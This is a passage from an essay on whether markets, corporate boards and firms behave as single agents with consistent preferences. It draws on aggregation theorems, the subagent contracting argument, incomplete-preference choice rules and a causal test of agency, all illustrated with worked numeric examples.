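Such behaviour doesn't require people to have very different tastes. Kirman describes a result he proved with Karl-Josef Koch in 1986, that consumers with identical preferences and almost identical incomes can generate any excess demand function of Debreu's kind. The construction fails only if the incomes are exactly equal, so that everyone is in effect the same person. *Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number* (2025) points out that the minimum price in Debreu's theorem matters mathematically,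 because the theorem doesn't extend in the obvious way to all positive prices. Kirman knew of a similar objection and thought his point still held.

The same people with the same goods can also have several equilibrium prices, and then even an observer who knows everyone's tastes and possessions might need to know the history to predict the price. Loi and Matta (2026), in *Monodromy of Walrasian Equilibrium Prices*, construct economies in which goods move gradually among three consumers until everyone has what they started with. Tastes and total quantities stay constant throughout, yet following an equilibrium price continuously along the way can lead to a different equilibrium. This requires at least three goods. Loi and Matta prove only that such economies exist, and they warn that following a price in this way is a geometrical exercise that does not show which equilibrium a real market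 would reach.

### When one consumer can stand in for a market

Many economic models nevertheless replace all consumers with a representative agent. William Gorman worked out in 1953 and 1961 when this is exactly right, requiring that total demand depend only on total income, however people divide it. Jackson and Yariv (2018) explain in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that, at any given prices, everyone must then spend an extra dollar in the same way, rich or poor. Alice and Bob fail this condition because she would spend 67 cents of the dollar on peppers and he would spend 33. Gorman's condition holds if everyone has the same tastes and buys twice as much of everything when their budget doubles. It also holds if everyone spends every extra dollar on the same good. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, think it fair to say that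 Gorman's representative "almost never exists".

They study a weaker kind of representative, whose tastes may change when the distribution of income does. It exists whenever each consumer's purchases grow in proportion to her budget, even if consumers' tastes differ. When Alice owns 20% of the wealth, she and Bob together spend 40% on peppers and 60% on mushrooms, as a single person with those tastes would. When she owns 80%, they spend 60% on peppers and 40% on mushrooms. So their market has a utility function as long as their shares of the wealth stay fixed.

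But trading shifts the shares. In the market where Alice owns 20%, suppose the outsider swaps as many peppers for mushrooms as anyone wants, one for one. A single person who always spent 40% on peppers would finish with 80 peppers and 120 mushrooms. Alice and Bob together finish with about 81.5 peppers and 118.5 mushrooms. Bob owns most of the mushrooms, which are now worth less, so Alice's share rises to about 22% and her taste for peppers has more weight. Treating the pair as one agent predicts the result fairly well here, but the prediction tends to get worse as the price change grows.

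Jackson and Yariv instead require a representative whose utility function belongs to the same family as the members'. Suppose two people will share a reward, and each has constant relative risk aversion, 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other. If the group gives their utilities equal weight, its relative risk aversion is 0.5 when the reward is 1 and about 0.24 when the reward is 100. Because the group's risk aversion changes with the reward, no one with constant relative risk aversion can represent it. When each person gets a separate share, only people indifferent to risk have a representative. These results matter to economists who estimate the representative's risk aversion as though it were a person's. They don't prove that a group can't be an agent, because the weighted sum of the two utilities is itself a utility function, and a group that always maximized it would satisfy the coherence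 criterion.

A market can also have a utility function when its members have none. Kirman reports an example by Jean-Michel Grandmont in which people's tastes are so widely spread that their peculiarities cancel out. The market then has a single stable equilibrium, and in the extreme case total demand matches that of one utility maximizer. Grandmont's only assumption about individuals was that they stay within their budgets. If fitting a utility function were enough for agency, this market would be an agent even though its members might not be.

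### A representative whom nobody agrees with

Kirman points out that a market's representative consumer may prefer situation A to situation B when every actual consumer prefers B to A, even if her choices exactly match their total choices. Michael Jerison gave the first numerical example in 1984, with two consumers who receive fixed shares of total income.

The disagreement arises because total purchases don't show why people buy less when a price goes up. Some switch to other goods, which doesn't hurt them much, and some cut back because the increase has made them poorer. Judging the harm requires separating these two responses. If the heaviest buyers of a good also cut back most when they are short of money, an observer who sees only averages will attribute too much of the decline to switching. The representative consumer then seems more flexible than the real consumers are, and seems to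 need less compensation.

*Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (Jerison, 1997) describes a community with equal incomes in which, after one price doubles, every consumer needs 56% more income than the representative consumer does to be as well off as before. If the representative needed 120 dollars, for example, each real consumer would need about 187. A government that doubled the price and left everyone with 150 dollars would make the representative better off and every real consumer worse off.

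It is hard to say how often this happens. Another version of *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* reports that small changes in consumers' preferences were enough to remove the disagreement in the examples then known. Jerison also found conditions that exclude large disagreements, such as fixed income shares together with goods that people always buy more of as they get richer. *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (Jerison 2023) explains that a planner who continually redistributed income to maximize social welfare would prevent the problem, since total demand would then follow the planner's preferences. But the same paper proves that a representative can exist without such a planner. According to *Beyond the Mean* (2024), one can test for the problem with data on how purchases vary between people, but not with averages alone.

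Such a market satisfies the coherence criterion, at least in its purchases. If we therefore say that it prefers A, we have to accept that what the market prefers may be bad for everyone in it. Kirman adds that the representative may stop matching the market when policy changes. He cites a study by Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe of rules that limit how much traders can borrow to buy shares. The rules constrain only some of the traders, so the representative who matched the market before the change no longer does, and an economist has to construct a new one. A utility function that fits every choice a market has made may therefore be a poor guide to how it will respond to new circumstances, which is what the adaptation criterion is about.

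### Majority voting on a board

Unlike traders in a market, a firm's directors can bind one another. A director who loses a vote has to accept the result, so the board doesn't get stuck as the pizza committee does. But majorities can contradict one another. Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tara must decide whether their company should buy a competitor, build a factory or pay a dividend.

| Director | Best | Middle | Worst |
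|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Buy | Build | Dividend |
| Sam | Build | Dividend | Buy |
| Tara | Dividend | Buy | Build |

Ruth and Tara prefer buying to building, Ruth and Sam prefer building to the dividend, and Sam and Tara prefer the dividend to buying. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. Suppose the current plan is the dividend, and a consultant charges 10,000 dollars to draw up each new plan. Ruth and Sam vote to pay for the factory plan, then Ruth and Tara vote to pay for the purchase plan, and then Sam and Tara vote to pay for the dividend plan again. The company has spent 30,000 dollars to return to its original plan, and the cycle can repeat. Each director voted for two of the three changes, but none would have voted for all three together. If the board had required unanimity, no change would have passed and the consultant would have earned nothing.

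Real directors would probably notice before long. A board can protect itself by never reopening a question, for instance by voting between two plans and then between the winner and the third. This stops the consultant, but now the plan introduced last always wins. If the directors start with buying against building, buying wins and then loses to the dividend, but if they start with building against the dividend, building wins and then loses to buying. Whoever sets the agenda decides the outcome, and an outsider who knows all three directors' preferences still can't predict the company's choice without knowing the order of the votes.

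If three directors were each equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three plans, their majority preferences would form a cycle in only 1 case out of 18. Duncan Black showed that cycles can't occur in one common situation, where the directors are deciding how much to spend and each has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. The median director's favourite then beats every alternative. Majority voting can therefore give consistent preferences to a company whose decisions mostly concern a single quantity, but this isn't guaranteed when the company is choosing among plans that differ in several ways.

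Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a rule turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one complete and consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options based only on how the members rank those two. Then one member dictates the result. Danan proves a related impossibility for risky options and members whose own preferences may be incomplete. Under similar conditions, a society's preferences can't both be complete and satisfy the independence axiom. He suggests using two procedures in turn. The society first applies a coherent rule that ranks one option above another only when all the weighted sums of members' utilities in a given set agree. Where they disagree, it uses a less coherent rule that always gives an answer, such as judging each option by the least favourable of those sums.

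### Overriding the majority to stay consistent

Votes on factual questions can also conflict, a problem the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call the discursive dilemma. Suppose our three directors agree that they should close a plant if and only if demand for its product is in permanent decline and they can't convert the plant to make something else.

| Director | Is demand falling for good? | Is conversion impossible? | Close the plant? |
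|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sam | Yes | No | No |
| Tara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director's views are consistent, the majority's views would put the board on record as believing that both conditions hold, that the plant should close if both hold, and that it should stay open. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure, majority voting or any other, can accept every consistent combination of individual views, give every member equal weight, settle each question in the same way from members' answers to that question alone, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

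Their reply, developed in *Group Agency* (2011), is that a group can stop settling each question separately. It can vote only on the two conditions and let the answer follow from those votes. Our board would then close the plant, although two of its three directors think it should stay open. Alternatively, the members can take a provisional vote on each question as it comes up, check the result against the group's earlier decisions, and choose which answer to reverse if they conflict. One can't discover what such a group believes by polling its members on each question. List and Pettit take this as a reason to treat the group as an agent in its own right, though one that depends entirely on its members.

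This keeps the company's beliefs consistent, but they can depend on the order in which the board takes up its questions. If the board first votes to keep the plant open and then agrees that demand is falling, it is committed to believing that conversion is possible, which Ruth and Tara both deny. Directors can also exploit the procedure. If the board votes only on the two conditions, Sam can keep the plant open by pretending to think that demand will recover, because the condition that demand is falling then fails by two votes to one.

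The solution also requires somebody to notice the contradiction. In a company, that may be a secretary who has the minutes of earlier meetings, or a lawyer who warns the directors that their reasons don't support their decision. Traders in a market can profit from finding prices that contradict each other. But when Carol and Dan's purchases at one price contradict their purchases at another, neither of them has made a mistake, and nobody would gain by pointing out the contradiction.

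## Whether members would contract their way to a single utility function

Nobody would gain from removing the contradiction between Carol's and Dan's purchases, but Alice and Bob miss out on peppers by vetoing each other's trades. An outsider offers to take 1 pepper from Alice and give Bob 2 mushrooms, and later to give Alice 3 peppers and take the mushrooms back from Bob. Under Soares's plan, they accept both offers and Alice gives Bob one of her 2 extra peppers, so each ends up with 1 more pepper than before.

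Alice and Bob have to agree on both trades before making the first. Once Bob has his 2 mushrooms, he would probably rather keep them than swap them for 1 pepper, and if Alice expects this, she will veto the first trade. So they need either an enforceable contract or a good deal of trust.

Soares extends the point to people who can't make side payments. Suppose an outsider will offer, with equal probability, either to give Alice $1,000,000 and take $1 from Bob, or the reverse. If they promise each other beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain about half a million dollars. But when the offer comes, one of them has to give up a dollar for nothing in return. Soares expects sufficiently smart people to keep the promise even if nobody can enforce it, because people with that policy end up richer on average. Wentworth points out that a pancreas and a thalamus won't make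 side deals over the body's energy, and that even the best financial markets consist of people who coordinate poorly.

### Giving up vetoes by lottery

*Why Not Subagents?*, by Wentworth and David Lorell, turns Soares's objection into a general argument. In its main example, John and David share a pizza and must both agree to any change of topping.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
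| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. We can't treat these disagreements as indifference, because anchovy would then have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, even though the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete when the system prefers one option to another but can't rank some third option against either.

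Suppose John and David start with mushroom or anchovy, each with probability 0.5, and get at most one offer. If they start with mushroom, they get an offer of anchovy with probability 0.4. If they start with anchovy, they get an offer of pepperoni with probability 0.8. Whichever offer they get, one of them vetoes it, so they keep what they started with. John's expected utility is 1.5 and David's is 2.0.

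John and David could sign a contract before they know which pizza they will get. John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy. David tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, gives up his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They now swap mushroom for anchovy with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and anchovy for pepperoni with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. Anchovy is as likely as before, but a probability of 0.2 has moved from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer. John's expected utility rises to 1.7 and David's to 2.2.

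The coin keeps the exchange balanced. If David always gave up his veto, the probability of anchovy would fall from 0.5 to 0.3. John would get 2.1, but David would get 2.0, no more than he had without a contract. The general method is to remove both vetoes, see whether the third option has become more or less likely, and restore one veto with just enough probability to cancel the change. This works only if both kinds of offer sometimes occur. If nobody ever offered anchovy for mushroom, John would have nothing to give David in return.

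After the coin toss, the pair's choices fit a utility function whichever way it lands. If it lands heads, they rank all five toppings, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If it lands tails, they still can't choose between anchovy and pepperoni, but both now rank above mushroom, so a utility function can give the two the same number. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a function always exists when no strong incompleteness remains. They sort the options into groups within which the system has no preferences, show that for any two groups the system prefers every option in one to every option in the other, and number the groups in order. While strong incompleteness remains, the members can gain from another contract, so they stop only when a single utility function describes the whole, provided that any contract is possible and bargaining never breaks down.

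The argument doesn't determine which utility function John and David will end up with. If David gives up his veto with probability q, John's expected utility is 1.3 + 0.8q and David's is 2.4 − 0.4q. Both do at least as well as without a contract for any q from 1/4 to 1. At 1/4 David gets the whole gain, and at 1 John does. A planner who counted David's utility twice might choose the coin toss, since anchovy and pepperoni would then both score 7 and mushroom only 4. But the table gives no reason to count David's utility twice, because we could multiply all his numbers by ten without changing any choice he makes. Soares accepted this point in his dialogue with Wentworth, and replied that the members must also have some shared idea of a fair division.

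### Thornley's reply: change the choice rule and keep the gaps

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that, oddly, the John and David in their model look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Suppose they have mushroom and know they will be able to swap it for anchovy and then the anchovy for pepperoni. If they consider only the next swap, John vetoes it and they never get the pepperoni. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who hopes to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems safer, blames this failure on how they choose, and thinks they could avoid it without filling any gap in their preferences.

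*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) explains how a gap differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will choose the first if we add a dollar to it. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if we add a dollar to the egg. This seems to make her vulnerable. She might swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, since she has no preference against either swap. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* uses sequences like this one to defend the axioms of expected utility theory.

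Thornley answers that she needs only a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg, she refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. The policy never makes her act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices.

Thornley proposed a second rule, Caprice, to avoid missing gains. It excludes a series of trades if another available series leads to a result that is at least as good by all of the agent's utility functions and better by at least one. The agent may choose freely among the rest. With two offers coming, John and David can't keep the mushroom pizza, because both would be happier with pepperoni. They can stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, and they still have no preference between those two.

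Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a formal version. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent considers the plans it still finds acceptable and picks any that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier stage. He proves that such an agent cannot be exploited and takes sure gains, even when chance events intervene. The agent's preferences may have gaps and need not be transitive, as long as no cycle contains a strict preference. He proves the result both for agents who make a new plan at every step and for agents who reason backwards from the end. Only the first proof requires that an event's probability not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

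### Whether precommitment would still pay

Wentworth objected, in the discussion of Petersen's proofs, that once an agent has picked a plan, it acts as though it had complete preferences that favour this plan. The agent could have picked another plan at the start, but that makes little difference to predicting its behaviour. On this view, Petersen's rule completes the preferences immediately instead of gradually.

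Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't choose between a bale of hay and a bucket of water. When the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we have not learned that it prefers hay. Tomorrow it might walk to the water, even if somebody has added a handful of hay to the bale. If the mule were merely indifferent, the extra handful would make it choose the hay.

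He concedes that surprises can narrow the agent's choices. Suppose our collector refuses to trade the album for the egg plus a dollar, and then somebody unexpectedly offers her the egg alone. She has to refuse again because she has already turned down something better, although she still can't rank the egg against the album. Petersen proves that this narrowing has a limit in settings without chance events. If we sort the options into classes whose members the agent can compare only with each other, the agent remains free to choose between the best options of different classes, however many surprises come.

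Wentworth expected an agent with gaps in its preferences to bind itself, making the same commitments that its subagents would negotiate, though he said he had never worked through the mathematics. Petersen replied that an agent following his rule already does as well as it predictably can by its own preferences, so it has no positive reason to bind itself. Thornley granted that it may have no reason to refuse commitments either. He counted this as an unsolved problem for his proposal, since something else might then remove the gaps.

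The contract with the coin toss is harder to justify for a single mind with gaps in its preferences, because it improves only the probabilities and never gives John and David a pizza that both prefer to the one they would have had. If they start with mushroom, it may give them anchovy, which John likes less, and if they start with anchovy, it may give them pepperoni, which David likes less. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* examines a conflict of this kind between two principles. Under Stochastic Dominance, we must prefer one gamble to another if it offers the same chances of outcomes we prefer. Under Statewise Maximality, we may keep a gamble that is guaranteed never to give us an outcome we disprefer. The paper defends Stochastic Dominance, but someone who accepted Statewise Maximality could refuse the contract without being irrational.

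John and David each have complete preferences, and each has a higher expected utility if he signs. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is therefore stronger for groups of people than for a single agent with gaps in its preferences.

A similar difference appears when a group tosses a coin between its members' favourites. Suppose John gives one restaurant 10 and another 0, David does the reverse, and both give the pizza place 4. The coin toss is worth 5 to each of them, so they agree to it, although as a pair they prefer neither restaurant to the pizza place. This is an ordinary compromise among friends, but a principle called *Negative Dominance* would forbid it in a single person. The principle rules out preferring a gamble when we prefer none of its possible results to any result of the alternative. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, given a rich enough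 range of options, incomplete preferences can't satisfy both this principle and the independence axiom.

Thornley's rule doesn't let a group do without contracts either. A collector who swaps the egg for the album needs only to remember what she turned down. But when John agrees to swap mushroom for anchovy on the way to pepperoni, he has to trust David, who prefers anchovy to pepperoni, not to veto the second swap. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) models even one person's ability to stick to a plan as cooperation among her successive selves, some of whom would rather do something else. In a group, the people who have to cooperate are separate individuals, and they may need a court to hold them to the plan.

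### What complete contracts would achieve

A market is complete if its members can trade contracts that pay out on any event that might matter to them. Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that a competitive equilibrium in such a market maximizes a weighted sum of the members' utilities. A member's weight is the inverse of how much an extra dollar would add to her utility, so rich people tend to have higher weights.

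For Alice and Bob, whose utilities are logarithmic, the weights equal their shares of the wealth. If Alice owns 20% of the wealth, a planner who maximized 0.2 times her utility plus 0.8 times Bob's would give her 33⅓ of their 100 peppers and about 11 of their 100 mushrooms. The market gives her the same amounts. At a price of 1.5 peppers per mushroom, her wealth is worth 50 peppers, and she spends two thirds of it on peppers and one third on mushrooms.

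If everyone agrees on the probabilities, complete contracts also keep these weights constant whatever happens. In the earlier example where Alice and Bob started equally rich, what their market bought depended on whose garden had the windfall. If they think the windfall is equally likely in either garden, each can promise the other half of it. Then, whichever garden has it, they stay equally rich, a mushroom trades for 1 pepper, and nobody accepts an outsider's offer to swap small amounts one for one.

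The same kind of agreement would have changed what they did when an outsider swapped unlimited amounts at that rate. Alice owned 20% of the wealth before the outsider came, and her share rose because Bob's mushrooms lost value. If they had agreed beforehand that she would compensate him to keep her weight at 0.2, they would have ended up with 80 peppers and 120 mushrooms, as a single person with one utility function would.

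So Wentworth and Lorell have good reason to offer economists the alternative title "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences". But those preferences depend on how much wealth each person had when they signed the contracts. If Alice had started with 80% of the wealth, the contracts would have fixed her weight at 0.8, and the same two people with the same goods would want to swap mushrooms for peppers instead of peppers for mushrooms. An observer therefore needs to know how much each person owned, as well as everyone's tastes, to work out the market's utility function. People also can't insure against the family they are born into, so some differences in wealth arise before anyone can sign a contract about them.

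### When members disagree about the probabilities

The argument is harder to make if the members expect different things. In the pizza example, suppose David thinks the chance of an offer to swap mushroom for anchovy is 0.05, while John still thinks it is 0.4. David now expects to gain very little when John gives up his veto. Unless both waiver probabilities are zero, at least one of them expects to lose. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might solve this, since people who disagree about the future can gain by betting on it.

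Bets help each member by her own estimate, but they don't give the group a single set of beliefs. Ann and Ben's bet on the weather left them with 88 and 44 dollars if it rained, or 48 and 84 if it stayed dry. Their utilities are logarithmic, so a group that weighted them equally would value the rainy outcome the same as about 62 dollars each, and the dry outcome the same as about 63. Such a group would refuse the bet whatever probability it assigned to rain, although both members want it.

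Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that this difficulty is general. No procedure can combine members' probabilities, whatever they are, into a single probability distribution, separately combine their utilities into a single utility function, follow every unanimous preference, and avoid making one member a dictator. Philippe Mongin reached similar conclusions in 1995 for people whose preferences satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms, under which a person's probabilities and utilities can be derived together from her choices. These results don't apply to groups with shared beliefs or, in some cases, to groups with shared tastes, but the members of a market normally share neither.

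Members with different beliefs can still agree on a contract that captures every mutual gain, as long as they let the weights on their interests change. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two people who build a machine to act for both of them. He proves that if no other policy would help one person without hurting the other, the machine must judge each person's interests by that person's own beliefs. It must also give more weight over time to whoever has better predicted its observations. If Ann and Ben start with equal weights and it rains, her weight becomes twice his, just as their bet left her with twice his wealth.

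An observer can still fit one utility function to such a pair by including the weather in the outcomes. The function weights Ann's utility by 2/3 and Ben's by 1/3 if it rains, and hers by 4/11 and his by 7/11 if it stays dry. The probability of rain is the market's price, 45%. A group that maximized the function's expected value would make the bet. But the function gives Ann's welfare more weight if it rains than if it stays dry, although neither she nor Ben cares about the weather for its own sake. The pair satisfies the coherence criterion only if we allow a goal that neither member would recognize as their own.

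Both sides also have to keep to the contract after one of them has lost a bet. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) observes that contracts between people with different beliefs tend to settle bets implicitly, and suggests that stating the bets openly might make the contracts more attractive. But Ben agreed to a smaller weight if it rained because he expected dry weather. Once it has rained, he would do better by reopening the negotiation.

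### Bargains that people fail to make

So far, John and David have known each other's utilities. If John could only guess how much David minds losing anchovy, David would have a reason to exaggerate. Any value of q between 1/4 and 1 benefits both, so David might push John towards 1/4 by claiming that only a low value is acceptable. John has a reason to understate how much he likes pepperoni, to push q towards 1. Sometimes both will claim too much and they will not reach a contract.

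Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining rules can remove this problem altogether. Suppose a seller and a buyer each know their own valuation of an object but not the other's, and either might value it more. Then no voluntary procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider pays a subsidy. If each valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars, the best procedure makes a sale only when the buyer's valuation is at least 25 dollars higher. The two then get about 84% of the possible gains on average, but miss almost half of the sales that would have benefited both.

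This weakens the last step of Wentworth and Lorell's argument. They say a group could keep inferior preferences only if bargaining broke down, but some breakdown is normal among people who keep their valuations private. Gaps can remain even when each member has bargained as well as possible given what she knew.

People also leave gaps in the contracts they do sign. The usual explanations are that writing contracts takes time, nobody can foresee everything, and the parties know different things. In *More is Less* (2024), Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart point out that contracts often omit even events that the parties could easily foresee and describe. They suggest that a clause about one event can make it harder to negotiate about others. For example, a bakery and a mill might agree on a price for flour during a rail strike. This would save an argument if the strike came, but if a flood came instead,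 the mill might insist on the strike price as the fair one, while the bakery might think a flood was different. In their model, when the two sides agree about what division is reasonable, they do strictly better by leaving the event out.

If so, a group's members may deliberately keep the gaps that Wentworth and Lorell expect them to fill. A contract about the strike might look profitable on its own but cost the bakery and the mill more in later disputes than it saves.

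*Why Not Subagents?* challenges economists who deny that markets have a representative agent. It argues that if the members are passing up gains, somebody could earn money by arranging the missing contracts. This is a fair challenge where contracts are cheap to arrange, and it gives us a reason to expect fewer missing contracts between large banks than between neighbours. But an entrepreneur has to find the parties, learn their preferences, explain the contract and enforce it. If this costs 100 dollars and the contract would gain its members 80, nobody can profit by arranging it, so it will stay missing.

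### Coase's firm

In 1937, Ronald Coase used the same kind of cost to explain why firms exist, with many people working under managers, when prices can already coordinate production. He argued that using prices is expensive because people have to find out what the prices are and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. They can avoid much of this with one long-term contract, in which a worker agrees to follow an employer's orders, within limits, in return for a wage. The contract can leave the details open, which helps when the employer doesn't know in advance what she will need. A firm tends to grow until organizing one more exchange inside it costs as much as making the exchange on the market.

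Suppose Carol opens a shop and wants Dan to spend each day either delivering orders or washing windows. If they bargain over each day's work, they waste time worth 15 dollars a day. If she pays him a wage and decides for herself, they save that time, but she may choose the job that is worse for the two of them together. For example, if clean windows are worth 5 dollars more to her than deliveries, but Dan would pay 35 dollars to make deliveries instead, telling him to wash windows costs them 30 dollars overall. The wage is still better than bargaining if she gives such an order on fewer than half of the days.

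In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, Dan has given up his veto over a range of tasks. He and Carol don't need a lottery or a list of future events, because her preferences settle every choice within that range. If she is consistent about deliveries and windows, so is the shop. Neither has to reveal a valuation each morning, though Carol may give bad orders because she doesn't know how much Dan dislikes the windows.

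This is an easier way to get a single utility function than bargaining, but it gives less support to the idea that the group is an agent. We can predict the shop's choices from what Carol wants, without attributing any goal to the shop. In a larger firm, managers share the authority and may use it for different ends, while the directors above them vote and can contradict themselves as Ruth, Sam and Tara did. Even in Carol's shop, her authority covers only what is in the contract. If she tells Dan to repair the roof, he can refuse, and they would have to bargain again.

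## The causal test of adaptation, applied to a firm and a market

Suppose the council closes the road outside Carol's shop, so fewer people walk past and more order from home. If Carol hears about it, she will probably tell Dan to make deliveries instead of washing windows. A shop where Dan washed the windows every day, whatever happened outside, would be just as consistent, so only the adaptation criterion, not the coherence criterion, distinguishes the two shops. Kenton and colleagues turn the adaptation criterion into a procedure in which an experimenter changes how one part of the world works and observes which other parts respond.

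### Variables and the mechanisms behind them

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The ordinary variables are the direction the mouse chooses, the square where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. The floor is icy, so 75% of the time the mouse goes the way it chose, and 25% of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10%. A mouse that chooses right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time, and one that chooses left gets it 30%.

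Each ordinary variable also has a mechanism, the rule for how it depends on the others. The mouse's direction comes from its decision rule, its final square depends on the chance of slipping, and its success depends on where the cheese tends to be. An experimenter can change an ordinary variable once, for example by picking up the mouse and putting it on the left, and the mouse has no chance to prepare. A change to a mechanism applies in every round, and she gives the mouse time to learn about it. If she starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time and the mouse switches to going left, its decision rule responds to where the cheese tends to be. A clever mouse would also switch if the cheese stayed on the right but the ice began to carry the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time.

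The experimenter finds these responses by varying one mechanism at a time and holding the others fixed. To test whether the mouse values the right-hand square for its own sake, she hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse wanted the square only for the cheese, it stops reacting to changes in the ice. To test whether the mouse's direction is a decision, she makes the direction irrelevant, for example by carrying the mouse to a random square whatever it chose. If it still turns towards where the cheese usually is, it is not turning in order to get the cheese, and a reflex would explain its behaviour better.

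### A firm that sets a price

Kenton and colleagues mention a firm that prices for profit but don't work through the example. Suppose that a firm charging P dollars a crate sells 100 − 2P crates a week, and that each crate costs it 10 dollars. Its weekly profit is

(P − 10)(100 − 2P).

The profit is zero at a price of 10 dollars, which only covers the firm's costs, and at 50 dollars, when nobody buys. The best price is halfway between these, at 30 dollars, where the firm sells 40 crates and earns 800 dollars. The ordinary variables are the price, the sales and the profit. Their mechanisms are the firm's pricing rule, its customers' demand, and the formula that gives profit from price and sales, which includes the unit cost.

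If customers become more sensitive to price, so that sales are 100 − 4P, nobody buys at 25 dollars or more. The best price is now 17.50, halfway between 10 and 25, and the firm sells 30 crates and earns 225 dollars. At its old price of 30, it would sell nothing. A firm whose managers learn about the change and cut the price to 17.50 has responded to the demand mechanism.

To test whether the firm responds for the sake of profit, we fix its profit regardless of the price it charges. Suppose the government collects all the firm's revenue, covers its costs, and pays the owners 800 dollars a week. A firm that acts for profit now has no reason to react to changes in demand, but the managers might react anyway if they are proud of running a big company. A firm that maximizes revenue would still charge 25 dollars under the original demand and 12.50 under the new one, even with its profit fixed.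 If our model includes only price, sales and profit, the procedure would lead us to count sales as a goal of this firm, because its real goal, revenue, depends on sales and is missing from the model.

We also have to check that the price is a decision. Imagine a firm whose clerk always charges three times the unit cost. At a cost of 10 dollars he charges 30, exactly the price that maximizes profit. If the cost rises to 20, he charges 60 and sells nothing, although a price of 35 would have earned 450 dollars. His price responds to costs, but he isn't trying to protect the firm's profit. To see this, suppose a regulator decides what customers pay and how many crates the firm ships, so that the firm's own list price affects nothing. A manager who changed prices for the sake of profit would no longer update the list when costs rose. The clerk would go on multiplying by three, so his price is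 not a decision.

The experimenter must also choose changes that alter the best action. If demand doubled at every price, to 200 − 4P, the firm's maximum profit would rise to 1,600 dollars, but its best price would still be 30 dollars, so even a perfect profit maximizer would not change its price.

### The assumption of optimal response

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies every decision and goal, and matches them to the right agents, under five assumptions. The most demanding is that all agents respond optimally to every change, given what the other agents do. The second is that an agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one. Otherwise, the firm with a fixed profit might change its price for no reason whenever demand changed, and would seem to have a reason. The other three are that the experimenter can impose any rule on any variable, that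 only decisions respond in the way the checks detect, and that each agent's decisions are connected only to its own goals. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds the decisions but may report some that aren't there.

Nobody can change a real company's demand curve at will or fix its profit for an experiment. Kenton and colleagues propose the procedure for thought experiments as well as real ones, and hope to automate it where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations.

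Real managers rarely find the best price either. If demand changes to 100 − 4P and a firm cuts its price from 30 dollars to 20, it earns 200 dollars instead of the possible 225. It has adapted, though not optimally. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, call this shortfall regret. They prove that, in almost all decision problems of a certain kind, anyone who keeps regret small across a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of their surroundings. An observer could reconstruct this model from their choices. While regret is small, the errors in the model grow in proportion to it.

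This suggests that adapting to one change is weak evidence of understanding. A manager who knows only that she should cut prices when sales fall will cope with the new demand curve, but will make mistakes when sales fall because a supplier's strike emptied her shelves. To price well after any change in wages, tastes or competition, a firm needs to know which of these affects which. The theorem doesn't require any one person to have the whole model, so it could be spread over a sales team, an accountant and a spreadsheet.

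However, Richens and Everitt cover only decisions that affect the payoff directly, not through changes in the agent's surroundings. Their theorem applies to our firm if we treat sales as part of the formula for profit, but not if we list sales as a separate variable that the price affects.

### A market with a fixed matching rule

Kenton and colleagues do not apply their test to a market, so the following example extends their method. Suppose 1,000 people trade mushrooms on an exchange. Each morning they submit orders for how much they would buy or sell at each price, and a computer finds the price at which purchases equal sales. At a price of P dollars, the buyers want 100 − 2P crates and the growers offer 3P, so the price is 20 dollars and 60 crates change hands.

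The government then taxes growers 5 dollars a crate. If we hold everyone's orders fixed, the computer announces a price of 20 dollars as before, and it would do so even if this ruined every grower. The growers, however, now keep only P − 5 dollars a crate, so they change their orders and offer 3(P − 5) crates. The price rises to 23 dollars and sales fall to 54 crates. In a model that includes the traders, the agents are the traders, each acting for their own gain. The matching rule is no more an agent than the installed thermostat was. (The company that runs the exchange may be one, since it would probably rewrite the rule if traders began leaving for a competitor.)

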